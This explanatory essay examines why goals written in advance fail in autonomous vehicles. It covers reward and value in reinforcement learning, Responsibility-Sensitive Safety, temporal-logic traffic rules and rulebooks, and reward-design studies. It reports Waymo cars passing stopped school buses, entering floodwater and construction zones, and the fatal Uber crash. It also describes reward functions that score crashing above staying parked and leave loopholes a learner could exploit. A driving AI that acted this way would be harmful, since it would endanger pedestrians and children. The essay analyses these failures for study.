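# Hardcoded Goals and Learned Values in Robots: Why Objectives Written in Advance Fail in Unpredictable Environments

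## What it means to give a robot a goal

A robot's goal is the standard for judging its behaviour as good or bad. A self-driving car's goal is something like "drive safely", and engineers can give it that goal in two broad ways. They can write the goal as rules or a score before the car is deployed. This is a hardcoded goal, and the car's own experience does not change it. Alternatively, they can let the car learn from signals that indicate how good each outcome was. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, works this way, though people still have to decide where the signals come from.

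In 2015 Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving car project (now Waymo), showed a conference near Detroit some of what the cars had encountered on ordinary streets in California. In one scene, a duck ran across an intersection while a woman in an electric wheelchair went back and forth, apparently chasing it. Urmson said that he would never have thought of this scenario, however long he was given, and that the official drivers' handbook didn't cover it (*Google Tests Autonomous Cars for Weird Situations on Surface Streets*, Government Technology).

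"Drive safely" could mean different things at that intersection. Google had the car wait until its sensors detected no obstacle. A human driver might have watched the two paths and gone through a gap. Waiting may not always be safer, because a stationary car is also a hazard. Urmson also showed a video in which a Google car stopped for the traffic ahead and the car behind ran into it. The phrase also leaves open whether frightening the woman counts as harm, and how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth. People settle such questions without noticing as they drive, but for a robot, somebody has to build the answers into some part of the system.

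### State, action, policy and environment dynamics

The state is the set of facts about the robot and its surroundings on which it bases a decision. Here those facts are the car's speed, its lane, and the positions of the duck and the wheelchair. An action is something the robot can do next, such as braking, creeping forward or staying put. The policy is the robot's way of choosing an action in each state. It can be a lookup table, a hand-written program or a large neural network, and it may involve some randomness. The environment dynamics are how the world changes after each action, usually given as probabilities, such as the chance that the woman turns back across the car's path if it creeps forward.

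Distinguishing the state from the policy matters because different faults can look the same to a bystander. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo stated in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US federal road-safety regulator, that the car detected possibly impassable water and drove on at reduced speed. So the car's state included the water, but its policy chose a bad action.

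Compare a collision that led to another recall later that year. A Waymo car had followed a police officer's hand signals, and then something briefly hid the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had reported to NHTSA a collision in Austin, Texas, in May 2026 that may be the same one: the car stopped where police were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear and then entered the intersection. If a car's state holds only what its sensors pick up at that instant, a hidden officer and no officer are the same state, and no policy can treat them differently. A state that also carries the memory "an officer has taken charge here" removes the problem. (Neither account settles what Waymo's software kept in memory.)

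Sometimes even the company can't say whether the fault was in the goal or the state. Waymo cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones, and in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) Waymo attributed this to the software wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. Wrong priorities are a fault in the goal, or at least in how the software turned the goal into a ranking. A better goal would not have helped the software recognise the zone, because that kind of failure is a fault in the state.

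### Reward, return and value

In reinforcement learning the robot receives a number after each step, the reward, which indicates how good that step was. The robot's task is to get as much reward as possible over the whole trip. That total is the return, and it often counts later rewards for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from time t onwards, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward for the next step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Later rewards count as much as the next one when γ is 1 and not at all when γ is 0.

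Take the intersection with some invented figures. The designers give the car 10 points for getting across without hurting anyone, −1 for each step it spends waiting and −1,000 for hitting somebody, and they set γ at 0.9. Suppose that if the car waits, the chase moves off after two steps and the car then crosses safely. Its return is

−1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2

Suppose instead that the robot goes at once, with a 99% chance of crossing safely and a 1% chance of hitting the woman, and that the trip ends there either way. The expected return is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −0.1, which is much worse than the return from waiting.

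A value function estimates the return a robot can expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state, if it then follows a given policy. For a car that waits, the value is 6.2 at the start, 8 after one step of waiting and 10 once the way is clear. Each step of waiting loses the car a point, but the value rises because the 10 points are getting closer. The next reward alone is a poor guide to action, because a car that compared only next rewards would choose going, with an average of −0.1, over waiting, with −1. A robot can learn value estimates by trial and error, correcting each one against what follows, without anyone supplying the 1%.

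The 1% is a fact about the street, while the −1,000 is the designers' decision about how bad it is to hit someone. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, going at once would have an expected return of 8.99 and beat waiting; the two options break even at about 1 in 266. If the designers had instead written −300, going at once would have an expected return of 6.9 and the car would go, though the danger to the woman would be the same. More driving could not show that −300 was wrong, because the car would use that number to judge its driving.

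In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto ask whether one number can represent a goal at all. Their answer is "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

### Three places to put the goal

People can express a goal as rules about behaviour. "Stay in lane" specifies an action for a given state without giving the reason. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), an account of a power cut in San Francisco, describes another rule, under which the car treats an intersection with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop. Rules like these are easy to state and fairly easy to check, since an observer can see whether the car stopped.

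A robot's goals can also conflict, and then something has to rank them. Waymo designed its cars to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, and also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In the autumn of 2025, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus moved off while its stop signals were still showing, because the software had classified the car as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the problem began only when a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The feature for keeping out of the way already existed, so the cars' behaviour changed although nobody had rewritten the instruction. The remedy was to rank staying stopped for the bus above getting out of the way, but that may not have been enough. NHTSA has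 since opened an inquiry into whether the update failed, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, as The Straits Times reported.

The second place to put the goal is in an objective about outcomes, such as "arrive without harm", which scores what happens and leaves the means open. Sutton and Barto recommend this for reinforcement learning, advising that a goal should specify what we want to achieve and not how. An outcome objective at least applies to the duck chase, since we can ask whether any action is likely to hurt someone, whereas "stay in lane" is irrelevant there. But the objective does not specify which action to take, so the car or its designers must still work out which actions lead to which outcomes, which takes either knowledge of the environment dynamics or experience.

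The third place is a value signal, which is any signal, including reward, that indicates how good an outcome was and that the robot learns from. This signal can differ from the outcome objective, although the two coincided in the worked example. The designers judge the car by the objective, while the learning system receives the signal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues build their framework on this difference in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They give each learning agent two scoring functions. A fitness function, analogous to reproductive success in animals, scores the agent's whole history from outside. A reward function supplies the numbers from which the agent learns. The designer then searches for the reward function that produces the fittest agents, and that function may reward things that are not part of the fitness function. One of their animal examples is that hungry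 rats will, under some conditions, explore an unfamiliar space before they eat. Exploring can help an animal survive, but the rat explores without having worked that out. Singh, Lewis and colleagues read the evidence as showing that evolution made exploring rewarding in itself.

The signal can also come from inside the robot's body, for example from a circuit in the car. Sutton and Barto still count its computation as part of the environment, because the learner "cannot change it arbitrarily".

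### Two meanings of "learned values"

In reinforcement learning, the phrase "a robot with learned values" normally means something more modest than what it suggests, which is a machine that has worked out for itself what is good. Switching between these meanings causes a lot of confusion.

In the modest sense, learned values are estimates of how much reward will follow. The reward is fixed, and the robot learns which situations lead to it. The 6.2, the 8 and the 10 were values of this kind. In the stronger sense, the robot learns a standard for what deserves reward. A program would do this if it trained on people's comparisons of recorded trips and then used what it learned to score new ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces only the modest kind. Singh and colleagues write that the reward function determines the problem the agent is trying to solve, and that the reward's source and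 meaning are irrelevant to the algorithms. If a designer changed the −1,000 for a collision to +1,000, the same algorithm would learn equally well which situations lead to collisions.

The confusion is understandable, because estimates can come to work like rewards. Singh and colleagues compare the reward in these systems to an animal's primary rewards, which evolution hard-wired, and the value function to secondary rewards, which become rewarding because they predict a primary one. A car that has often earned reward by hanging back near wheelchairs will assign a high value to hanging back, which may look like consideration from outside. One way to tell the difference is to stop rewarding the behavior. In animals, a secondary reward loses its effect unless the primary reward continues to follow it. Likewise, if hanging back stopped leading to reward and the car went on learning, the value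 it assigned to hanging back would drop.

The same is true of frightening the woman. Even if the designers leave fright out of the reward, the car may learn to avoid causing it when frightened people tend to move in ways that lead to delays or collisions. If fright has no such effects, the car won't learn to avoid it even after a hundred million miles, because more driving only improves its estimates of a reward that doesn't include fright.

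### Three kinds of unpredictability

"Unpredictable" also has several meanings. In the simplest, an event happens by chance but its odds are known. If the designers know that the woman turns back across the car's path one time in a hundred, they can't predict what she will do today, but they can use the 1% in their calculations, as above.

In other cases, designers know that an event can happen but not how likely it is. They have thought of the woman turning back, and the car's state can represent it, but they don't know whether it happens one time in a hundred or one in a thousand. With the rewards above, the car should wait if it is one in a hundred and go if it is one in a thousand. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 may also belong here, depending on exactly what was unknown.

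Waymo had a rule for dead traffic lights, and its cars got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars occasionally requested confirmation before moving, and with nearly a third of the city without power, so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed and some cars sat in streets that were already jammed. Waymo had set up these checks early in its deployment. They had worked in smaller outages, but the company had not planned for so many requests at once.

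The last kind consists of events or features that the designers never represented. Nobody had assigned odds to the duck chase, accurate or not, because nobody had listed it as a possibility. How much of an event is missing can vary. Google's software had no entry for a woman chasing a duck, but it could detect that something was in the way, so the car was able to wait. It presumably did not represent the chase itself, which explains why the wheelchair keeps turning around and which a human driver would use to guess where it will go next.

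The industry's term "edge case" blurs these distinctions. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* defines it as a situation so unusual that nobody thought to program the car for it, which confuses how rare a situation is with whether anyone represented it. A federal regulator objected to the label in a July 2026 letter, writing that "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". How many times a fleet encounters a rare situation also depends on how far it drives. Something that happens once in a million miles would have come up about twice in the 1.8 million miles Google's cars had driven by the time of Urmson's talk, and about a hundred times in the 100 million that Waymo claimed by the end of 2025.

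An event left unrepresented by one designer or driver may be familiar to others. In a "rolling road block", the California Highway Patrol slows a freeway by weaving a patrol car across all the lanes with its lights on. The police plan these and local drivers know them, but the motoring journalist Mack Hogan had never heard of one when he moved to the state. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, he recalls that he was confused, slowed down and stayed behind the police car. A Waymo car in the same position tried to drive past.

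## Writing safe driving as rules

Traffic law already consists of rules, so an obvious way to tell a car to drive safely is to translate those rules into a form software can apply. A speed limit is a number and needs little translation. But "keep a safe distance" doesn't specify a number, and a red light governs a sequence of events, which a single number can't describe. Two laws can also require a driver to do opposite things at once. Researchers have developed a formalism for each of these problems, but each still leaves some decisions to people.

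### A formula for a safe gap

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) comes from Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company. It starts from the duty of care in tort law (the law of compensation for harm), which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out to interpret that duty precisely enough for engineers to prove that a car complies with it.

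"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" requires that a car never cause an accident and that it drive carefully enough to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. It doesn't require that the car never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a busy highway can't stop one of them from hitting it, and a designer could rule out that position only by keeping the car parked. The paper breaks the requirement down into five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

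The rule about hitting someone from behind shows how the method works. One car (the follower) drives behind another (the leader) in a single lane, and the gap between them must be long enough for the follower to stop in time even in the worst case. In that case, the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The follower takes some time to respond, may accelerate in the meantime, and then brakes less hard than the leader did.

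Let v be the follower's speed and u the leader's. The follower takes time ρ (rho) to respond, accelerates at no more than a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The leader brakes at no more than B. In the worst case, the follower travels vρ + ½aρ² while responding and reaches a speed of v + aρ. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed s travels s²/2b before it stops, so the follower travels another (v + aρ)²/2b. The leader stops after u²/2B.

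It is enough to compare the places where the two cars stop. Because b is smaller than B, once the cars have the same speed the leader is the slower one from then on, and the gap shrinks until both are stationary. The gap is therefore at its smallest either at the start or at the end. The minimum safe gap is the follower's total distance minus the leader's, or zero if that comes out negative:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

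Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the response time is 1 second, the follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, it will then brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Then

d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m

When the gap falls below this distance, the situation counts as dangerous and the follower must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except exceed the assumed acceleration. Then it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is already stationary, it must not set off. The proof that such a car never hits the one ahead is by induction. Each dangerous spell begins at exactly the safe distance, the proper response prevents a collision during that spell, and the same argument applies to the next.

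The calculation includes an acceleration term even though few drivers speed up towards a braking car. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method's logic, explains that the follower could behave in any way during the response time, so the calculation has to assume the worst case. In this example, that assumption adds 11.5 m to the gap.

Now change one number. If the follower can only count on braking at 2 m/s², the calculation becomes

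d = 20 + 1 + 22²/4 − 25 = 20 + 1 + 121 − 25 = 117 m

The required gap has more than doubled, although the speeds and the leader's braking are the same. If designers assume the car can brake at 4 m/s² but a slippery road limits it to 2, a car following at 56.5 m will hit the stationary leader at about 15.6 m/s (35 mph), even though it followed its rule throughout. The leader's braking matters too, though less. If the leader brakes at 10 m/s² and the designers assumed at most 8, the safe gap is 61.5 m instead of 56.5 m.

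Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the leader brakes harder than assumed, the proof no longer holds and there might be an accident, and that the follower cannot know the leader's true limit. Designers could avoid this risk by assuming that the leader can stop instantly. That assumption treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, so the last term of the formula becomes zero and the gap in the first example grows to 81.5 m. Traffic could not flow normally with gaps that large, so the researchers want regulators to set reasonable values for braking limits, with different ones for wet roads, ice or snow.

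Those values depend partly on facts. Engineers can measure how hard a car brakes on ice, and a fleet can record how often leaders brake harder than 8 m/s². But engineers can't determine from those recordings how often is acceptable, given that a longer gap slows everyone down. Someone has to decide that, as with the −1,000 for hitting someone in the duck-chase example. The proof also assumes that the car has detected the leader and measured its speed correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing errors separately, by having at least two independent systems look for each object.

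### Traffic law in temporal logic

One snapshot of the road is enough to check an RSS gap, but many traffic laws concern what happens before or after something else. Linear temporal logic extends ordinary logic to cover this. In its notation, G p means that p is true at every moment from now on, and F p means that p is true now or at some later moment. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications*, a survey of such methods, illustrates the idea with a rule that if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the intersection. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) offers this only as an informal example, but it is instructive to write it out word for word:

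G(red → F stopped)

The trouble starts with "stopped". If it means stationary before this particular intersection, then a car that sees the red light from 200 metres away and arrives on green has to stop anyway. If it means stationary before any intersection, the car can run this light and satisfy the formula by stopping at the next one, because F sets no deadline. A better version drops the stopping altogether:

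G(red → ¬enter)

Here ¬ means "not", and "enter" is true only at the moment the car crosses the stop line. If it were true the whole time the car was in the intersection, a car that was halfway across when the light changed would break the rule whatever it did next.

Human drivers never notice these choices, because they already know what the law is for. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) calls traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". The paper writes a set of rules from the law on dual carriageways in linear temporal logic and evaluates the result on a public dataset. It argues that without a formal version of a rule, a planner can't take it into account and nobody can monitor compliance in simulation or testing.

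A later version of the logic, metric temporal logic, adds time limits, and researchers have used it to express parts of German traffic law and the Vienna Convention, the international treaty on road traffic. The survey also describes formulas that score how well a car complies instead of only returning true or false. With a required gap of 56.5 m, for example, a car at 60 m would score +3.5 and a car at 50 m would score −6.5. A planner can use such a score to prefer a small violation to a large violation of the same rule, but not to decide whether being 6.5 m too close is worse than straying over a line.

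### Ranking rules that conflict

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a method used on the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a possible outcome violates a requirement of law, ethics or local custom. The designers must put the rules in order of priority, and that order then ranks the outcomes. If the rules are fully ranked, the best outcome is the one that violates the top rule least, and a lower rule matters only when outcomes tie on every rule above it.

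Suppose a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line and nothing coming the other way. The designers want it to leave the cyclist 1.5 m of room, stay on its own side of the line and not waste time. It has three options, with invented figures for how far each one violates each rule:

| Rule | Stay behind | Pass within the lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for the cyclist (metres short) | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
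| Solid line (metres over) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Delay (seconds) | 60 | 0 | 0 |

If the rules are ranked in the order of the table, leaving the cyclist enough room comes first, which eliminates passing within the lane. Staying inside the line comes next, which eliminates crossing it to pass. So the car stays behind the cyclist, even for ten minutes, because no delay can outweigh crossing the line by even a centimetre.

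The designers could rank the delay rule above the solid-line rule. The car then pulls out and gives the cyclist room, which is probably what most people would want here. But it will also cross a solid line to save a single second wherever no higher rule prevents it. A third attempt might keep this ranking but count only delay beyond 30 seconds. If the car would be stuck behind the cyclist for a minute, it crosses. If the wait would be 20 seconds, neither option violates the delay rule, so the solid-line rule breaks the tie and the car stays put. This works, but it adds another number that somebody has to choose.

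A rulebook does not have to rank every rule against every other. The ranking is a pre-order, so designers can leave two rules unranked where they have no view, and some pairs of outcomes then cannot be compared. Censi and colleagues also work out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints. This matters to a company that wants to adapt its cars to another country without reconsidering every earlier decision.

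### Why the exceptions multiply

The red-light formula is about as simple as a traffic rule can be, yet it is wrong in several situations. A police officer may wave the car through on red. Some places allow a turn on red after a full stop. If the light is dead, "red" is false and the formula lets the car drive in, which is why Waymo needed a separate rule to treat such intersections as four-way stops. Each fix adds more to define, such as who counts as an officer and which of several drivers the officer is waving at.

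Exceptions can also conflict with other rules and with each other. Fifty rules make 1,225 pairs, and although most pairs will never clash, somebody has to find the ones that do. Formal methods help with this. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each traffic rule into a timed automaton, a simple machine with a clock, and running the machines in parallel to find rules that conflict. But the search covers only the rules and road features that somebody has written down. The same difficulty arose with RSS, even on a single-lane road. It needed exceptions for a car in front that rolls backwards down a hill and for one that reverses fast into a parking space, since people would not necessarily blame the car behind in either case.

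Lawmakers deal with this by using words like "reasonable", which cover cases that nobody has listed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that what counts as careful depends on social norms, which change over time and which courts clarify case by case after accidents. There may therefore be no detailed standard for a new kind of accident until a court has considered one, and a programmer who needs a number beforehand can only guess what the court will decide. Erring on the side of caution doesn't always solve the problem. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust would satisfy one possible reading of "careful", but it would block traffic in many cities.

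RSS replaces "reasonable" with a handful of parameters for regulators to choose. In practice, regulators have kept the open-ended standard for robots as well. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution", given the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the young pedestrians. The investigation covers more than the posted speed limit. According to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), the car was doing about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. If that is right, it was well under the limit but may still not have been cautious enough.

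### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

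Radar first detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she had not yet entered the car's lane, according to Fortune (2019). But the software classified her as a vehicle and then changed the label several times. Streetsblog (2019) lists the labels as vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Without a settled label, the software could not correctly predict her path. The NTSB linked the failure to where she was crossing, writing that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reported.

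At the 20 m/s of the earlier example, a car is 112 m away with 5.6 seconds to go and 24 m away with 1.2 seconds to go. Even braking at 8 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop, plus the distance it travels during any response time. Software that must identify an object before predicting its path may use up all the time that good sensors have gained.

The mistake in Uber's software concerned the environment dynamics rather than the goal. The software treated something close to the law on where pedestrians ought to cross as a description of where they do cross. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that Uber's engineers cared less about people outside crosswalks. Adding a rule such as "never hit a pedestrian", however highly ranked, would not have changed the outcome if it applied only to objects that the software had labelled as pedestrians.

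The human safeguard failed along with the software. NTSB investigators recorded that an operator was in the driver's seat. Uber later made extensive changes to the system.

### Waymo and the school buses

The law on school buses is one of the clearest traffic laws. According to NHTSA, all 50 US states require drivers to halt for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The agency opened an investigation into Waymo's cars in October 2025 after an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car, with no safety operator on board, that came out of a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, passing close to the students getting off, and drove away down the other side past the extended stop arm.

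Waymo's explanation, in the recall report it filed with NHTSA that December, was the conflict described earlier between stopping for school buses and keeping out of the way of priority vehicles. In rulebook terms, the requirement to stay put could lose to the requirement to get out of the way. (Waymo has not published how its driving system combines written rules with learned parts, so this describes the behaviour in the filing and not the code behind it.)

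This ranking problem could have gone unnoticed for a long time, since it caused no trouble until the release of 20 August 2025 changed the system's predictions. An engineer who reviewed the two requirements before August might reasonably have seen no conflict, because in practice they rarely applied at the same time.

Waymo's engineers found the problem in October. On 30 October the company decided to send out a correction before the next regular release, and by 17 November every affected car had it. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and of no collisions. Waymo describes the car under the new ranking as "appropriately remaining stationary" for a bus. The word "appropriately" calls for judgement, which suggests how hard such words are to avoid even when describing a software fix.

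CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that, according to the school district in Austin, Texas, Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the fix was complete. It also reports that the company refused the district's request to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo had tied only 12 citations to the defect, so at least eight of Austin's 20 had another explanation or none yet. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes a letter in which the district said that, in one of the Austin incidents, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

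An incident on 12 January 2026 shows another way for a sound rule to fail. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students on the other side of the road. After three human drivers went past the bus, the car asked a human remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed before the assistant answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and the driver behind followed it.

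The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. But if the software accepted the remote assistant's "No", its state no longer contained a school bus with active signals, so a requirement to wait for one would not apply, however highly it was ranked. The designers could add a rule that a remote "No" never overrides lights the car has detected itself. They would then need to decide what happens when the car's detection is wrong, and correcting such mistakes is presumably one reason for having the assistant.

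On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the fix worked and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. The later incidents make up most of those the agency had identified, though Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is not public. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", as reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

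Both statements are weaker evidence than they may seem. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, whereas nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. Most incidents could fall in the longer period even if the cars were passing buses less often per school day, though the problem would still not have gone away. Waymo's figure covers a summer holiday, and a citation depends on somebody recording the violation and pursuing it. The bus in the January incident had cameras for catching drivers who pass the stop arm, but violations may go unrecorded where buses have no such cameras.

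### The crash record

Waymo generally answers criticism by citing its crash record. In late 2025 it claimed that its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Its chief safety officer gave the same pedestrian figure as "twelve times fewer" in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). By November 2026 its figure for serious-injury crashes was 95% fewer, according to Head Topics. These are Waymo's own numbers, but NPR notes that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers.

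The record is compatible with everything in the school-bus filings, because no school-bus incident in the recall involved a collision and so none would appear in a count of crashes. Waymo has also claimed to be better than human drivers around school buses specifically. Five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January, which suggests that the human standard is not high, but one morning in Austin is not enough for a comparison.

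Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, which at 30 mph is one for every 30 million miles. Waymo's driving system had covered 100 million miles by July 2025. On those round figures, human drivers would have had about three fatal accidents over the same distance, so the record provides much more evidence about injuries than about deaths. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also think society will want machines to be a thousand times safer than people, which would take 30 billion miles to demonstrate. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported for Waymo in 2025, driving that far would take almost 300 years.

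They add that the count must restart whenever a line of the planning software changes. Taken literally, this would make any record worthless on the day of an update, which seems too strong. But the August 2025 release illustrates their concern. The cars had driven more than 100 million miles before it, and none of those miles could have revealed a behaviour that the release introduced.

### What written rules make possible

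The main argument for rules like those of RSS is that engineers can prove things about them without waiting for accidents. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) takes RSS from formal verification to testing, which gives the proof some connection to the running software. RSS also doesn't depend on how a car chooses its actions, so engineers can use it to limit a learned driver.

The proof holds only when its assumptions do, as the slippery road example showed. But the assumptions are written down, so someone who thinks 4 m/s² is too optimistic for Michigan in January can find that number, dispute it and recalculate the gap. That is much harder when the assumption is spread across the weights of a neural network.

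Written rules also give outsiders something to audit. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo detailed questions about its cars' ability to follow school-bus laws in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency could be this specific because the law states what a car must do. It would probably be harder to ask such specific questions about whether the cars had been considerate enough. The recall report that followed identified the two requirements that had conflicted, the release that caused the conflict, and the dates of the repair.

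Enforcing a rule does not require knowing why a car broke it. The Austin school district had no access to Waymo's software and no theory of what was wrong with it, but it had a law and a list of times the cars had broken it. The district could also act before anyone was hurt. Judged only by whether the cars arrived without harming anyone, almost all of those trips would have counted as successes, and not waiting made them slightly faster.

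## Scoring driving with a single number

Unlike a rulebook, a reward function handles the slow cyclist by scoring outcomes. Its designers choose the outcomes they care about and give each one a weight in points, and the function adds up the points. Each outcome trades off against the others at a fixed rate, so none has absolute priority.

Suppose the designers penalise the car 1 point for each second of delay, 50 points for each metre it goes over the solid line, and 1,000 points for each metre by which it passes too close to the cyclist. If the car would be stuck for 60 seconds, the penalty is 60 points for staying behind, 700 for passing within the lane and 40 for crossing the line, so the car crosses. If the wait would be 20 seconds, the penalty for staying behind is only 20 points, so the car waits. These weights make the car switch at 40 seconds without a special threshold like the 30-second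 one the rulebook needed.

The same weights also apply in situations nobody considered when choosing them. Suppose oncoming traffic makes crossing the line impossible and the cyclist will be ahead for twelve minutes. Staying behind adds a 720-point penalty, so the car squeezes past, leaving 80 cm instead of 1.5 m. The designers can raise the weight above 1,000, but at any finite weight, a long enough delay would still outweigh the cyclist's clearance.

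### Which outcomes, at what price, and for whom

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists outcomes that a driving score may need to cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. If designers leave an outcome out, its weight is zero, as it was for frightening the woman in the wheelchair. They can also count an outcome twice, for example by including both a collision penalty and a charge for repairs, which cover the same dented bumper.

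Even progress, which looks like the easiest of these to measure, is hard to capture in a single number. One taxi service might always drop its passengers exactly halfway to their destinations, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 50% progress, but Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for their own commutes, and most people probably would too. Counting only arrivals would distinguish the two services, but it would score a trip that ends one street from home the same as one that never starts.

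Choosing the weights is even harder, because the outcomes come in different units. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, a day in court or time in prison. Late braking may frighten a passenger even if the car was never in danger. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything into money, and were surprised by how many outcomes already have a price. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure that government agencies use to weigh small changes in the risk of death against costs. At that rate, removing a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian is worth $1.16, and a car should take a slower, safer street if the time its passengers lose is worth less than that.

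Anyone can check and dispute that calculation, which is an advantage over a weight that someone picked because it seemed to work. It still involves ethical choices, because it weighs a passenger's delay against a pedestrian's risk, and because what people will pay for safety depends partly on how much money they have.

Passengers and pedestrians have a stake in the score, but so do taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and people who live along the route. The right balance between their interests may differ from city to city. In 2021, Knox and colleagues found no research on ways to measure how well a score fits all these interests. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) partly fills this gap with a metric that compares a person's preferences among ways of behaving with the preferences a reward function implies. The paper warns that the metric may mislead designers if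 the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. And if a passenger and a pedestrian disagree, a reward function that matches one person's preferences well will match the other's poorly.

### Crashing versus staying parked

Knox and colleagues examined reward functions from 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, 10 of them closely. Only one of those 10 papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a trip, so the team relied mostly on writing to the researchers.

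"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" presents eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four shows a fault: hints about how to drive that change the goal, a ranking of trips that people would reject, the wrong tolerance for risk, or a loophole that a learner can exploit. The other four look for warning signs, which are missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the problem.

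The check on rankings is easy to apply. Take one trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and another in which the car stays safely parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the 10 reward functions allowed the researchers to estimate both scores (a crash seemed to be impossible in the tenth paper's task), and seven of the nine scored the crash higher. These are their estimates for four of the nine:

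| Simulated task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway driving | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
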